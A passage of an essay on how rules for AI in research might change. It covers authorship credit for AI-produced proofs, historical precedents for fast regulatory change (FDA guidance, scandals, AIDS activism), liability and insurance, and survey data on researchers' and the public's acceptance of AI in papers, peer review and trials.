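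OpenAI took the opposite position when it presented ten mathematical results, before its much larger release in October. Its staff accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness but said claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the system had produced them. One person who helped write the declaration, quoted in the blog post, called it clever and "extremely political" to accept all the responsibility and none of the credit.

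Both sides want humans to be responsible, so they differ mainly over credit, but the blog post describes one practical consequence. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts and formalised the proofs, but by their own account the system produced the mathematical arguments. On a strict reading of the rule, OpenAI may have nobody it can name as an author, in which case the journals couldn't publish the results even if they were all correct.

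A reader of the post argues that credit and blame should go to the same party, so an AI company that wants credit for its system's successes should accept liability for its failures. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman thinks the declaration may put individual credit above progress in mathematics, and that losing some credit may be worth it for more theorems. This is persuasive for theorems that others can readily use, but less so if the loss of credit means that fewer people train as mathematicians and nobody is left who can check or explain the results.

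### What makes a rule change quickly

The FDA took seven months to relax its position on informed consent through guidance and seven years to make essentially the same change through regulation, which comes close to a controlled comparison of the two legal instruments. In December 2016 Congress allowed the agency to let ethics boards waive informed consent in some minimal-risk trials. The FDA issued guidance in July 2017 saying it would not object if boards did so, but it did not put the waiver into its regulations until January 2024.

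The number of bodies that must agree fits the record better than the type of instrument does. E6(R3) took five years although it is a guideline, while Congress has passed a major drug law in less than a year. A small committee of editors wrote ICMJE's rules, and one office issued the patent guidance. The Common Rule needed agreement from sixteen agencies, and E6(R3) needed it from regulators and companies on several continents. Guidance is fast largely because an agency can issue it with fewer people's consent, which is also why the next administration can withdraw it.

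After a scandal, the rules can change within a year or two. In the autumn of 1937, the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed about a hundred Americans. By June 1938, Congress had passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. In July 1972, newspapers revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. Two years later, Congress passed the act that led to today's ethics boards.

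Scandals almost always tighten rules, because it is usually easier to identify the people harmed by a bad study than those who would have benefited from a delayed one. AIDS patients were an exception. They knew they were dying while they waited for drugs, and they protested outside the FDA's headquarters in October 1988. By the end of 1992, the agency had a formal route for approving drugs based on early measurements such as immune cell counts. The protesters changed the evidence the FDA required, but its reviewers stayed in charge. Reviewers also stayed in charge during COVID-19, when most of the added speed came from temporary priorities.

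If an AI-run study killed a participant, the rules would probably tighten within a year or two, even for many kinds of study that posed no such danger. For the rules to loosen as quickly, AI might need to offer a visible benefit to an equally visible group of people waiting for it.

Fear of liability slows change even where the law permits it. An institution gains little by dropping a check and may get all the blame if something goes wrong, so many still have staff confirm exemptions that the Common Rule would let them automate. Insurance could help. Doctronic took out malpractice cover for its AI system before the Utah pilot began, which gave any injured patient someone to claim from even without a doctor's signature on every prescription renewal.

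Liability could also tighten the requirement without any new rule. American regulations already count reckless fabrication as research misconduct, and Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI to conduct research without reviewing the output is reckless. They admit that punishing a scientist for an AI system's fabrication would be unprecedented. A single such misconduct finding would give authors a stronger reason to read their papers than most journal policies written since 2023.

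The law might also make AI systems themselves liable. Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell or use AI agents to press for this, since it would shift responsibility away from them. The researchers doubt it would happen quickly. American corporations have had legal rights for more than 130 years, but patent law still doesn't recognise them as inventors.

Competition between countries seems to change the rules slowly. Australia introduced its notification scheme in 1991, and for three decades the United States did little to match it. American officials began to press for faster early trials only after China overtook the United States in phase 1 trials. Competitiveness was also a stated reason for the European and British reforms. Competition mostly shortens deadlines and simplifies paperwork without removing human review, perhaps because a country that dropped review could lose the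 confidence of foreign regulators, whose approval its companies need to sell drugs abroad.

### What scientists and the public would accept

In a survey of about 5,000 researchers that *Nature* reported in May 2025, more than 90 percent accepted using AI to edit or translate a paper, and about 65 percent accepted using it to draft text. But over 60 percent thought it inappropriate for AI to write the first version of a peer-review report. A journal that let AI draft papers would therefore meet less resistance from researchers than one that replaced its referees with AI.

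Respondents to such surveys choose to take part, and what researchers say differs from what they do. At the cancer research journals, for example, about one review in twenty contained AI text in 2024 despite a ban. The signatures on the Leiden Declaration don't show how widely its position is shared either, because people who disagreed with it had no equivalent list to sign.

Public attitudes matter more for trials, which need volunteers. The Pew Research Center reported in 2023 that 60 percent of American adults would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. The question was about medical care rather than research, and few respondents had used a capable chatbot at the time. They might worry more about joining a trial that no human had approved, since participants take on risk partly for other people's benefit.

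Neither survey included information on how often humans and AI make mistakes. Someone who objects to an AI ethics review might think differently after learning that the human board had approved a study with a forged medical licence, or that the AI system had missed a third of the errors planted in a test. Researchers could tell prospective volunteers both facts and ask which review they would want before taking a trial drug.
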